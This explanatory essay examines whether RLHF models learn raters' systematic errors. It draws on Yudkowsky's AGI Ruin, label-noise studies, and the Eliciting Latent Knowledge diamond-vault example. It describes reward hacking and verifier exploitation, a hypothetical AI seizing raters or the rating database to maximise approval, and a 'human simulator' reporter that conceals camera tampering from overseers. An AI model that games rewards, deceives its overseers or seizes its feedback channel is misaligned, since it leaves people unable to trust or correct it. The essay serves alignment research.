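# Systematic Errors in Human Ratings: Whether a Learner's Inductive Bias or Better Data Can Overcome Them

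## Predictable rating errors and why they matter for training

Companies that build AI systems train them partly on human ratings. People compare or score what a model has written, and training adjusts the model to write more of what they rated highly. The method suits tasks for which nobody can write down an exact measure of success, such as giving useful advice or summarising an article fairly. But raters make mistakes, and while some are accidents, such as a tired rater pressing the wrong button, others follow patterns. For example, people tend to trust fluent writing, and they often cannot check claims outside their own field.

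Researchers disagree about what a capable learner will do with predictable rating errors. Some hope that, with enough ratings, it will learn what the raters meant and ignore the errors. Others expect it to learn the errors too, because a learner that predicts ratings well must also predict the mistaken ones.

### How ratings train a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a *pretrained model*, one that has already learned to predict large amounts of text before it sees any ratings, and it runs roughly as follows:

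1. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one.
2. Developers train a *reward model* on these choices. It takes in a question and an answer and returns a score, and training fits the scores so that they predict which answer raters will pick.
3. Developers adjust the pretrained model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

The reward model replaces the raters in the last step, which needs far more judgements than people could supply. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, call this model of human preferences a core piece of the process. If it misjudges which answers are good, training encourages the final model to make the same mistakes.

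A standard formula links scores to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the reward model's predicted probability that a rater picks A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 1 predicts that the higher-scored answer wins about 73% of the time.

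Suppose raters score confident answers higher even when those answers are wrong. They are comparing two answers to the question "What is the capital of Myanmar?": answer A, "Yangon, definitely", which is false, and answer B, "I think it's Naypyidaw, but I'm not certain", which is true. Most of the raters don't know the capital and judge by tone, so the group picks A 70% of the time. The scores that best fit these choices put A ahead of B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The last step of training then pushes the model towards answers like A, possibly even if the model learned the right answer in pretraining. This happens even though the reward model predicts the raters' choices as well as any model could.

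The *intended concept* is the rule that the trainers want the model to learn, which in this example is that an answer is good if it is true. The *rating process* is whatever produces the ratings, including the raters' ignorance, habits and biases. On most questions the two lead to the same rating, and RLHF would be useless if they did not.

Where they differ, the rating is an error, which can be random or systematic. A *random error* is a wrong rating that nobody could predict from the item. A rater who misclicks once in fifty comparisons, regardless of the answers, makes random errors. A *systematic error* is a wrong rating that recurs on a describable kind of item, such as a confident false answer to a question that the rater cannot check. It need not recur every time. In the Myanmar example, 30% of raters chose correctly, but the error is still systematic because anyone who looks at the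 pair can predict which way most raters will go. Collecting more ratings averages out random errors but only makes systematic ones easier to see.

### Two rules that fit the same ratings

Even ratings with no errors can leave it unclear which rule a model should learn from them. Suppose raters mark each answer good or bad, and all of them know the capital of France but none knows the capital of Myanmar. They judge an answer by the facts when they know them and by its tone when they don't.

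| Question | Answer | Verdict if "good" means true | Verdict of the rating process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France? | "Paris, definitely." | good | good |
| Capital of France? | "Lyon, definitely." | bad | bad |
| Capital of Myanmar? | "Naypyidaw, definitely." | good | good |
| Capital of Myanmar? | "Mandalay, perhaps." | bad | bad |
| Capital of Myanmar? | "Yangon, definitely." | bad | good |

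If the training data contain only the Paris, Lyon, Naypyidaw and Mandalay answers, then "true" and "what these raters would approve" fit the data equally well, and a million more items of the same sort would not distinguish them. The two rules give different results for the Yangon answer, and which one the trained model follows there depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, which is everything about the learner, apart from the data, that makes it prefer one rule over another that fits the data equally well. This includes the network's design, the training procedure and whatever the model retains from pretraining. A learner that favours short rules might settle on "true", which has one clause where the raters' rule has two. A learner that knows little geography might find the raters' rule easier to learn, since it requires no more facts than the raters have.

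If the training data includes the Yangon answer, marked "good" by the raters, the two rules no longer fit equally well. "True" now gets one item in five wrong, and the raters' rule gets none wrong. A learner can still end up with "true", but only if its preference for that rule is strong enough to outweigh the worse fit, so that it treats the Yangon mark as a mistake. An inductive bias must be much stronger to overrule evidence than to break a tie, and optimists and pessimists about human ratings often have different cases in mind.

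### Yudkowsky's claim

The best-known statement of the pessimistic view is item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. *AGI Ruin* lists his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, to kill everyone. Human raters, he writes, make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". He argues that a system that learns faithfully from their feedback will therefore learn an inaccurate description of what people want, because the best predictive explanation of their answers also predicts their errors, including the higher scores they give when they are misled. In his view, a system that perfectly learned and maximised what the ratings refer to would kill the people who gave them.

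Yudkowsky adds that this is a fact about the environment, not the optimiser. The errors are in the ratings, so a cleverer learning algorithm does not remove them. In the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, he says that none of the listed difficulties is impossible to overcome in principle. His complaint is that nobody is on course to overcome them in time, on the first attempt that matters.

Item 20 is about errors that raters would make even without being deceived, such as when rating a fixed list of answers written years ago. This problem is easy to confuse with the one in item 18, where Yudkowsky points out that a system can earn high ratings by deceiving, corrupting or replacing its raters.

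Eli Tyre ran into this confusion in 2023 while working through the list. That November, he and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, published their written conversation about item 20 on the forum LessWrong as *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023). Tyre first took the item to be about raters' feedback on a system's own outputs, which selects for outputs that look good but are not. He then wondered whether people could avoid this by scoring a fixed set of described outcomes instead, but saw that a system trained against the resulting reward model would learn to game that model. Wentworth agreed that selecting for outputs that look good is a deadly problem, but said it was not quite the one in item 20.

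The claim combines three assertions, and a person can accept one while rejecting the next.

The claim that rating errors are regular is a claim about people, and Wentworth supports it with everyday examples, several of them from memory. How happy people say they are during an activity matches poorly with what they predicted beforehand or remember afterwards. Visitors to a theme park may spend almost the entire visit standing in queues, but the queues make up perhaps a third of what they remember. People also underestimate how much a long commute will wear on them. One reader of the conversation added the example of asking how much a society should be willing to spend to save one child from leukaemia. He thought most people would say that no cost is too high, which is the proper thing to say but would be a terrible rule for setting a budget.

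Wentworth dislikes the word "bias" for these errors because it suggests ratings that are roughly right. He thinks human ratings are, in many situations, predictably and spectacularly far from what people want. That seems fair for questions about what makes a life go well, where his examples come from, but it is much less obvious for questions a rater can check, such as whether a piece of arithmetic is correct. The phrase "compactly describable" in Yudkowsky's sentence also matters. A learner could easily learn a short rule such as "Raters trust a confident tone when they cannot check the facts." An error that followed only from a detailed psychology of each rater would be much harder to learn, though still predictable in principle.

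Yudkowsky's claim that a good learner learns the raters' errors is true, almost by arithmetic, of the best possible predictor. In the Myanmar example, any reward model that doesn't give the false answer its lead of 0.85 predicts the raters worse than one that does. But a real training run doesn't search all possible predictors. It starts from a particular pretrained model, changes it in small steps, and stops at some point. Whether the model learns the raters' errors, and how soon, therefore depends on the run as well as on the ratings.

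Tyre found it hardest to see why maximising a reward model's scores would be lethal. He reasoned that a model that is wrong in some places should do some harm there, but he didn't see why it would kill people. Wentworth replied that an approximation is harmless if it is roughly correct everywhere, but dangerous if its scores are wildly wrong in some regions, because a system that searches hard for high scores will find those regions. If a powerful system's goal were the approval of the actual raters, it could lock them into mechanical suits that make their fingers press the thumbs-up button. If its goal were only high recorded ratings, it could seize the software and fill the database with approvals.

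When optimisation is weak, the raters' preference for confidence does not lead to the lethal outcome. A chatbot that learns this preference drops its hedges and misleads some of its users. The lethal outcome requires a system that can act on the world at large and aims at high ratings, and item 20 does not show that training on ratings produces a system with that aim. Wentworth himself notes that the item is compatible with a world in which developers train an AI on labelled examples of happy and unhappy people, ask it for more of the happy kind, and get what they wanted. He does not expect this to happen, because a system that pursues ratings gets more reward wherever ratings and happiness diverge during training, and he thinks this is enough to make the system pursue ratings. That is a separate argument, and one can accept everything in item 20 and still doubt it.

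### The opposing hope

Optimists can accept that raters err in predictable ways but deny that this settles what a model will learn. A pretrained model has been trained on encyclopaedias, textbooks, arguments and corrections, and to predict all that text it probably has to distinguish true from false to some extent. Ratings match that distinction most of the time. On this view, they mainly indicate which of the model's existing concepts the trainers have in mind, and a modest number may be enough. The raters' tendency to favour confident falsehoods would be an extra rule that the model has to learn and retain, and it would help with only a small share of the items.

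People manage something similar. A pupil whose textbook has misprinted solutions will often conclude that the book is wrong, rather than that multiplication works differently for those problems. The comparison makes the hope look somewhat stronger than it is, since the pupil can check the sums without the book. A model would likewise need something besides the ratings to detect where they are wrong, and optimists differ on what that could be. Most point to pretraining or to a general preference for simple rules. Tyre tentatively suggested a version that relies on quantity, in which a trillion varied examples of happy situations would rule out a harmful misreading of "happy".

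There is also some hope that the lethal step, at least, may not follow. Training on a reward strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, so a model could learn a slightly distorted sense of a good answer without pursuing high ratings for their own sake. Its errors would then do about as much harm as errors in a product usually do.

By the end of the conversation, Tyre could restate the pessimistic argument to Wentworth's satisfaction and was willing to accept it about as much as he accepts any argument about what superintelligent systems will be like. The dispute resumed a few months later around Zack Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, an invented debate between an optimist named Simplicia and a pessimist named Doomimir. Simplicia points out that neural networks can learn to read handwritten digits from labels that are mostly noise, and asks why biased ratings should lead to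 death rather than slightly worse performance. Davis and Wentworth continued the debate in the comments, where Wentworth wrote Doomimir's part and other readers joined in with experiments on deliberately faulty labels. They disagreed about what those experiments had measured.

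## What more data does to random and to predictable errors

In the digit-reading experiments that Simplicia cites, the networks learned to read digits even though most of the labels were wrong. But the researchers chose the wrong labels at random, without regard to the picture, and extra data reduces the effect of such errors. When errors follow a rule, more data makes a learner more likely to reproduce them, because every new instance is further evidence for the rule.

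### Why random errors average out

Suppose raters reverse the right verdict 10% of the time, whatever the item. If a true answer is rated 1,000 times, about 900 of the ratings will be "good". If raters reverse the verdict 40% of the time, about 600 will be. Collecting more ratings makes it more certain which verdict raters favor, but doesn't change that verdict.

A learner often sees each item only once, but it can combine evidence from different items because it is looking for one rule that covers them all. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, calculated how many examples this requires. In their model, a teacher labels each example correctly and then flips the label with probability η, which is below one half and the same for every example. The learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest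 labels.

Take a candidate rule that is wrong on a share d of the items. It disagrees with a label if the rule is wrong and the label right, or if the rule is right and the label wrong. Its rate of disagreement is therefore

$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta)$$

The right rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with the labels at rate η, and every other rule disagrees more often. With enough data, the right rule will have the lowest disagreement rate. But flips narrow the gap between it and the other rules. Without flips, a rule that is wrong on 5% of items has a disagreement rate 5 percentage points higher than the right rule's. At a flip rate of 40%, the gap is only 1 point (41% against 40%). Detecting a difference of size s in a random sample takes on the order of 1/s² examples, so flips multiply the data needed by about 1/(1−2η)². That is 1.6 times as much data at a 10% flip rate, 2.8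 times at 20%, 25 times at 40% and 2,500 times at 49%.

The learner doesn't need to know the flip rate in advance, because it can estimate the rate from how often the best-fitting rule disagrees with the labels. However, Angluin and Laird prove that finding that rule can be computationally intractable even for simple families of rules. Their result is therefore about how much information noisy labels contain, which a real learner may fail to extract. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result for neural networks, in the limit of unlimited data, in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. With K categories, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as random errors affect less than (K−1)/K of the labels, or 90% for ten digits.

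### Learning from labels that are mostly wrong

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They kept every correctly labelled image and added up to 100 randomly labelled ones for each. Because some random labels are right by luck, 11 labels in every 101 were correct at the highest setting, compared with 10.1 by pure chance. A four-layer convolutional network, a design suited to images, still classified 91% of new digits correctly. A perceptron, the simplest kind of network, reached 40%. On CIFAR-10, which has photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, a larger network reached 85% with ten random labels for each correct one.

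To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. Counting the random labels, the total rose from about 22,000 to about 510,000, a factor of 23. With α random labels for each correct one, the right digit's share of the labels exceeds any wrong digit's by 1/(1+α). By Angluin and Laird's reasoning, the total data needed should therefore grow as (1+α)², which gives nearly the same factor, 21.

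Rolnick and colleagues explain the result this way. Each example in a training batch pushes the network's weights in some direction. Random wrong labels push in conflicting directions and roughly cancel out, while the pushes from correct labels add up. As this explanation predicts, larger batches made training more robust to wrong labels.

Rolnick and colleagues also tested noise that made some wrong digits more common than others. With 20 noisy labels for each correct one, uniform noise gives the right digit about 14% of the labels and each wrong digit about 9.5%. They increased the share of the most common wrong digit until it tied with the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two were almost equally common. Which wrong digits were common made little difference, though favouring easily confused digits did slightly less harm than favouring random ones.

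This is good evidence that a network can learn the right labels despite a biased labeller. But the bias depended only on the digit. Every picture of a 4 had the same chance of receiving each wrong label, and the right label was still the most common for every picture. With human raters, the right answer may not be the most common. In the Myanmar example, 70% of them pick the false answer.

### Errors that depend on the item

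Angluin and Laird give a small example in which a false rule fits the labels better than the true one, even though under half the labels are wrong. There are two items, *a* and *b*, and the true rule is that both are positive. Item *a* makes up 10% of the examples and its label is wrong 60% of the time. Item *b* makes up the other 90% and its label is wrong 48% of the time. The true rule therefore disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while the false rule "only *b* is positive" disagrees with 47.2%. More data will only confirm that the false rule fits better.

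The false rule can fit better than the true one even when the overall error rate is much lower than in their example. If the labels on *b* were always right, only 6% of all labels would be wrong, but the false rule would disagree with 4%. The result depends on whether labels are wrong more than half the time on some kind of item that a rule can pick out. Researchers who use labelled text as data face the same problem, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that systematic errors can mislead even in large samples.

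Errors that occur less than half the time still matter to a reward model, because it learns how strongly raters prefer one answer as well as which one they prefer. If ratings flip at random with probability η, a preference of probability P becomes η + (1−2η)P, so with 10% flips a 90% preference becomes 82%. These flips weaken every preference but don't change how the answers rank. Raters who favour a confident tone help some answers and hurt others, so a good but hesitant answer can rank below a worse one even if most raters in any single comparison aren't misled by the tone.

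Some predictable errors favour neither side. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports simulations in which raters' choices flipped more often on pairs with a feature unrelated to the true preference. The learned preference still pointed in the right direction when the features followed a bell curve, as it does under random flips, but turned away from that direction when they were skewed. So raters who favour long answers teach the model to write them, while raters who merely make more mistakes about long answers may do little harm.

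### How many ratings it takes for an error rule to pay

One can estimate how more data affects predictable errors by comparing two descriptions of the same ratings. Minimum description length, a standard way to trade simplicity against fit, means choosing the description that takes the fewest total bits to state the rule and record whatever the rule fails to predict.

One description consists of the intended concept plus a record of which ratings depart from it. If a share ε of the ratings are errors, the record takes on average

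$$H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits per rating, where H is the binary entropy. The other description consists of the intended concept plus a rule that predicts the errors. The rule costs K bits once, and if it predicts every error there is nothing further to record. Both descriptions contain the intended concept, so its length cancels out. After n ratings, the record of unexplained errors has cost nH(ε) bits, and the error rule becomes the cheaper choice once

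$$n > \frac{K}{H(\varepsilon)}$$

A plausible value for K is 500 bits. The sentence "Raters trust a confident tone when they cannot check the facts." has 63 characters, which take 504 bits at the usual eight bits per character. A learner would also need information about what counts as a confident tone and which facts raters can check, but a pretrained model probably already contains some of both.

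| Predictable errors | Random flips added | Bits saved per rating by the error rule | Ratings before the rule pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 0.141 | about 3,500 |
| 0.1% | none | 0.0114 | about 44,000 |
| 2% | 10% | 0.049 | about 10,300 |
| 2% | 40% | 0.0023 | about 218,000 |

At a 2% error rate, 3,500 ratings contain about 70 errors, and at 0.1%, 44,000 ratings contain about 44. A learner therefore needs more ratings before it benefits from learning the rule behind a rarer error, but a few dozen instances are enough in either case. The rule doesn't have to be exact. If the tone misleads raters on only 70% of the relevant items, and the overall error rate is still 2%, the learner benefits from the rule after about 4,300 ratings.

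Random flips make systematic errors harder to detect. With 10% flips added to the 2% case, the intended concept disagrees with 11.6% of the ratings, and the concept plus the error rule disagrees with 10%. The rule now saves only H(0.116) − H(0.10), or 0.049 bits per rating. Flips at 40% multiply the ratings needed to justify the error rule by about 62, but multiply the data needed to find the intended concept by only about 25. Noise could therefore help keep a learner on the intended concept, but only until there are enough ratings to justify the error rule.

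For purely random errors, that point never comes, because no rule predicts them. They can only be described one at a time, as they already are in the record.

The calculation shows the direction of the effect of more data and roughly how that effect grows. Its figures aren't forecasts for a real model, because training isn't a search for the shortest description of the data, and a rule that is short in English may be hard for a particular network to represent.

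The number of ratings needed also depends heavily on K. If describing the errors took 500,000 bits, the 2% case would need about 3.5 million ratings. If every mistake had its own cause, K would grow with the number of mistakes, and the rule might never save more bits than it takes to describe.

K can also be negative. "Sounds confident" is a much shorter rule than any account of which statements are true. If the raters' verdicts really followed such a simple rule, the rating process would be shorter to describe than the intended concept and would fit the ratings better, so a learner would prefer it from the first rating.

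### The mistakes of real annotators

Simulated errors are convenient because researchers know exactly how they arose, but finding out which errors people make takes evidence from real labelling. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats human labelling as a measurement and traces its errors to the item, the annotator and the circumstances of the work, instead of assuming they are random.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, whose correct categories the researchers already knew. Three workers labeled each image. A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority vote was wrong 9% of the time. If all the images had been equally easy to mislabel, two or more of the three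 workers would have erred on only 8.3% of them, so the vote would have been wrong at most 8.3% of the time. The difference is small, but it suggests that mistakes are concentrated in particular images or categories, where extra votes help less.

Wei and colleagues got a much clearer result from a direct test. They divided each category into five groups of similar images and counted how often each wrong label appeared in each group. For comparison, they made an artificial set of errors that matched the workers' errors in each category but did not depend on the individual image. The groups had similar wrong labels in the artificial set, but differed so much in the workers' labels that the result would arise by chance with a probability of about 10⁻³⁶. Workers also confused some pairs of categories, such as trucks and cars, much more often than others.

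They then trained the same network on both kinds of errors. With labels from a single worker, it scored 4.5 to 6 points lower on correctly labelled test images than with the matched artificial errors. A harder version used a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one. In that version, 40% of labels were wrong and the gap grew to 9 points. Since the two sets had the same mix-ups between categories, the gap comes from which images within each category were mislabelled.

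The harm was limited, however. Even in the harder version, the network reached 78% accuracy from labels that were only 60% right, so it didn't simply reproduce the workers' labels. DivideMix, a method that discards labels it classes as probably wrong but still learns from the images, did almost equally well on human and artificial errors. On CIFAR-100, a related set with 100 categories, the ordinary network's gap between the two kinds of error was only 1.2 points. Some of the "errors" there were also reasonable. Workers tended to choose "man" for photographs of a man holding a flatfish, where the official label was usually "flatfish".

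### What a network learns first

A network with enough capacity can fit every label in its training data, including the wrong ones, but not all at once. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains this by the same cancelling that Rolnick and colleagues describe, in which random wrong labels push the network in conflicting directions and so have little effect early in training. In theory, simplified linear networks also learn the strongest correlations between inputs and labels first and noise late, according to *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021). Stopping training early is therefore a simple defence against random errors.

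More data is a weaker defence against predictable errors, because a predictable error is a pattern shared by many examples. Those examples change the network's weights in similar directions, so their effects add up just as they would for a true pattern. Errors may still do less harm if they are rare. A pattern in 2% of the ratings affects the weights less than one in the other 98%, so a network will probably learn the intended concept first and the exceptions later. Stopping training between the two would then work, provided someone could tell when to stop. If the error is common or very easy to detect in the input, there is less time in which to stop.

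Wei and colleagues found that their network memorised training images more readily when trained on human labels than on artificial labels with the same overall pattern of errors. They attribute this to human mistakes occurring on ambiguous or misleading images. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes similar results from earlier work on BERT, a language model from 2018, which performed well despite artificial label errors but substantially worse with realistic errors that depended on the item.

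### Patterned errors in training language models

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, and with so little data even random errors can hurt. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* flipped labels on customer reviews that three models were learning to classify as positive or negative. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy fell by less than one point for GPT-2 and by about four points for a small Qwen2 model. With 40% flipped, GPT-2 fell from 91% to 76% and Qwen2 from 94% to 58%. In theory, a 40% flip rate requires 25 times as much data, but the models were given no extra data.

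Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random and patterned errors. Their model reads a message and chooses from named options, such as which department should handle it. Trained on 2,818 examples that another language model had written and labelled, it reached 86.9% accuracy. Replacing 20% of the labels with random wrong options lowered accuracy to 83.5%. When the replacement was always the wrong option that the model most easily confused with the right one, accuracy fell to 79.4%. They estimate that the training set with random errors was as useful as about 1,100 clean examples, and the one with patterned errors as useful as about 455.

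The right label was still the most common one for every category, so enough data should overcome both kinds of error. With twelve options and a 20% error rate, random errors give each wrong option less than 2% of the labels, while patterned errors give a single wrong option all 20%. Patterned errors therefore leave the right label with a narrower lead, which takes more data to detect. That may be why the pattern of errors mattered here but hardly mattered on MNIST, where Rolnick and colleagues had far more examples. Each of Khan and Misri's noisy results comes from a single run, and no human labellers were involved. They also chose the confusable options by looking at the test items, which may exaggerate the difference.

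A model's own errors seem to be worse still. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models learned from their own answers to gradually longer problems. They tolerated random answers on up to 80% of the newest problems, but their own answers did more harm than random ones of similar accuracy. *SIMIT* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, gives a reason. Errors unrelated to the input don't change the best solution, while errors that match the model's existing mistakes reinforce them.

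Models can also carry a labeller's errors over to new material. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026), a large language model marked the names in training texts, and a smaller model learned from those labels. On separate test texts, about 79% of the names that the smaller model missed, and 81% of those it marked only in part, were in places where the large model had also made errors. The overlap was 55% for names assigned to the wrong type. Some overlap would occur anyway, since both models can fail on a difficult passage, but the differences between error types suggest that the smaller model learned some kinds of error from the large model more than others.

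Correcting labels can improve systems when new designs do not. For about a decade, standard systems for working out which sense of a word a writer intends scored between 79% and 83%. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes relabelling their usual training corpus with a frontier language model and retraining three of these systems with no other change. The three systems improved by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled. This shows that the old labels had been limiting the systems' scores, but it doesn't separate the effect of patterned errors from that of random ones.

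### When the model chooses what gets rated

The calculation with K bits assumes a fixed collection of items. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers that earn the rewards, so it can turn a rare error into a common one. Most of the controlled evidence comes from training in which a program, called a verifier, checks each answer and rewards the model for those that pass.

Random verifier errors behave much as Angluin and Laird's flips do. Let J be 1 minus the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, minus the share of right answers that it rejects. If both shares equal η, J is 1−2η, the same factor that shrinks the right rule's lead. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) argues from theory and from programming tasks that, while J is positive, random errors mainly change how long training takes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, broadly agrees,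 with exceptions. In one experiment, a Qwen model whose rewards were reversed on 40% of questions reached 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with correct rewards. A Llama model in the same study collapsed when 30% were reversed, which J alone doesn't explain.

Predictable verifier errors can do far more damage than random ones at the same rate. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the verifier for simple arithmetic tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, wrongly rewarding answers that contained the word "python" cut the model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Wrongly rewarding answers that opened with "Certainly" left it stuck at 64.3%. When the verifier made the planted error only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the overall error rate is a poor predictor of the outcome.

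The model has to be able to produce whatever triggers the error, and with many real errors it can't. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a well-known test of random errors generated new errors on every pass through the data, whereas a faulty set of program tests makes the same mistake on the same task each time. Such errors are predictable, but they may have nothing in common that a model could learn. In a study by Zhang and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, such leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points while accuracy on new tasks barely changed.

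Better algorithms have not helped much so far. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used wrong labels that, according to Gupta and Joshi, came from the model's own wrong answers. With these labels, five improved training methods did no better than the standard one, and all fell well short of what the same model achieved with correct labels.

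## How a learner chooses between two rules that fit the same ratings

A developer who knows that raters make predictable mistakes could leave out every item they might get wrong. The remaining ratings would all be correct, so a learner would gain nothing by copying errors. But these ratings would fit "true" and "what these raters would approve" equally well, as the Paris, Lyon, Naypyidaw and Mandalay answers do, so the learner's inductive bias would determine which rule it learned.

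In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) looked for a training method that would reliably make a learner choose the right rule. They proposed one method after another and, for each, described a situation in which it would fail.

### The diamond and the reporter

In the report's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery too complicated for people to operate. The system relies on a *predictor*, a model that takes in camera footage and a possible series of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate the predicted footage, a reward model learns from their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose footage should score well.

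Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera show a false picture. People would rate the footage highly because the diamond seems to be there. But to forecast that footage correctly, the predictor would almost certainly have to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a *reporter*, an extra part that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

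People can't label tampering that they can't detect. They can train the reporter on easier cases, such as those where a weak AI is in control and its tampering is always obvious, and hope the reporter also answers honestly in the hard cases.

To show how this could go wrong, the report assumes that the predictor and the people both reason with a *Bayes net*. This is a network of variables with links showing which depend on which, so that observing some of them lets one infer the probabilities of the rest. The predictor's variables need not match people's. It might record what is at every point in space, whereas a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". Two very different reporters could come out of the training:

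- The *direct translator* takes what the predictor has worked out and converts it into people's terms. To find the diamond, it checks the recorded positions and reports which of the person's categories they fall under.
- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | Footage | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
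|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | diamond | yes | yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | empty pedestal | no | no |
| A robber takes it after doctoring the camera | diamond | no | yes |

Christiano and colleagues use a simple predictor that contains a Bayes net, though a real network won't contain one so tidy. They argue that it would be odd for a method to work on realistic predictors but fail on this one, and they doubt that a messier predictor would make honest reporting easier to train.

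### Why more labels don't break the tie

If the training data contain only correctly labeled cases like the first two, both reporters answer every question correctly, however many cases there are.

Wrong labels favour the human simulator over the direct translator, just as the Yangon answer favoured the raters' rule over "true". If the labellers miss some well-hidden tampering, the simulator repeats their mistake and matches their labels, while the direct translator reports the tampering and does not match them. Christiano and colleagues say that training would favour the simulator if people ever make a mistake. That is slightly too strong, because it applies only to systematic errors, not random ones.

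Correct labels on cases that fool people would favour the direct translator instead. A person can produce such labels by operating the vault, trying to deceive the people watching, and then labelling the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer therefore gets the label wrong.

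But training could produce a better simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after considering all hundred weaknesses. It would match the operator's labels about as well as the direct translator does, and it would still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody knows.

AI assistants might teach people that physics, so that they could label such attacks too. The report's objection is that this could take too much computation, since the goal is a method that needs only slightly more than training the predictor alone. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can explain why they fold that way, so predictors could keep advancing beyond what people had time to learn. People could instead try to adopt the predictor's own Bayes net, but the net that predicts best might have no variable for "diamond", in which case they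 couldn't use it to label questions about diamonds.

These objections describe possible failures without estimates of how likely they are. The report treats its research as a game between a builder, who proposes a method, and a breaker, who only has to describe one coherent situation in which the method fails. One such situation doesn't show that ratings usually produce human simulators. The report does show that labels separate the two reporters only where the labeller knows something that the simulated person doesn't, and nobody can guarantee enough of these cases when the system knows more than people do.

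### Penalties that could favour honest answers

Developers can add to a learner's inductive bias with a *regulariser*, a penalty on some property of a model other than its mistakes. If both reporters fit the labels perfectly, the learner chooses the one with the lower penalty, however small the difference. If the labels contain predictable errors, the human simulator fits them better, so the learner chooses the other reporter only if its penalty is lower by enough to outweigh that better fit.

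**Complexity.** The human simulator needs a whole model of how people think to answer even one question. The direct translator only needs to locate the relevant human concepts in the predictor, so a penalty on complexity should favour it. This may not hold for a much larger predictor, because the translator may have to grow while the simulator stays the same size, since people are no more complicated than before. Translating a predictor's state into "three people are in the room" is easy if it represents the world as solid objects, but gets harder if it uses molecules, atoms or fields. The report calls this example unrealistic, but notes that existing networks already look complicated enough inside to make translation hard. The simulator may also be simpler than it seems if the predictor already models people, because the simulator could reuse that model.

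**Computation time.** To answer even a simple question, the simulator has to infer everything a person would conclude from the footage, while the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. A large predictor is again a problem, because the translator might have to check a great many of its 10¹³ variables. But the simulator's work could grow too if people's own inference problems are hard enough, so the counterexample assumes that the training cases are fairly easy for people to work through. Harder cases may not help, because neither reporter could solve a problem such as breaking an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues find this approach more hopeful than the earlier ones and can't rule out that a cleverly chosen dataset would make it work.

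Developers could penalise a reporter for its own computation plus all the computation behind the predictor variables it reads. This could favour the translator, because the simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor calculates last, while the translator can use earlier variables. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, which rips after he has gone. The translator can report the theft once the predictor has worked it out, but the simulator also needs the later footage to determine whether people will notice the rip.

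In the counterexample, the robber first tampers with the camera, then steals the diamond only if he is certain not to be caught. Once he has tampered with the camera, people are bound to believe the diamond is safe, but whether he will take it is still undecided. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it is certain either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think it is will finish sooner than an honest reporter.

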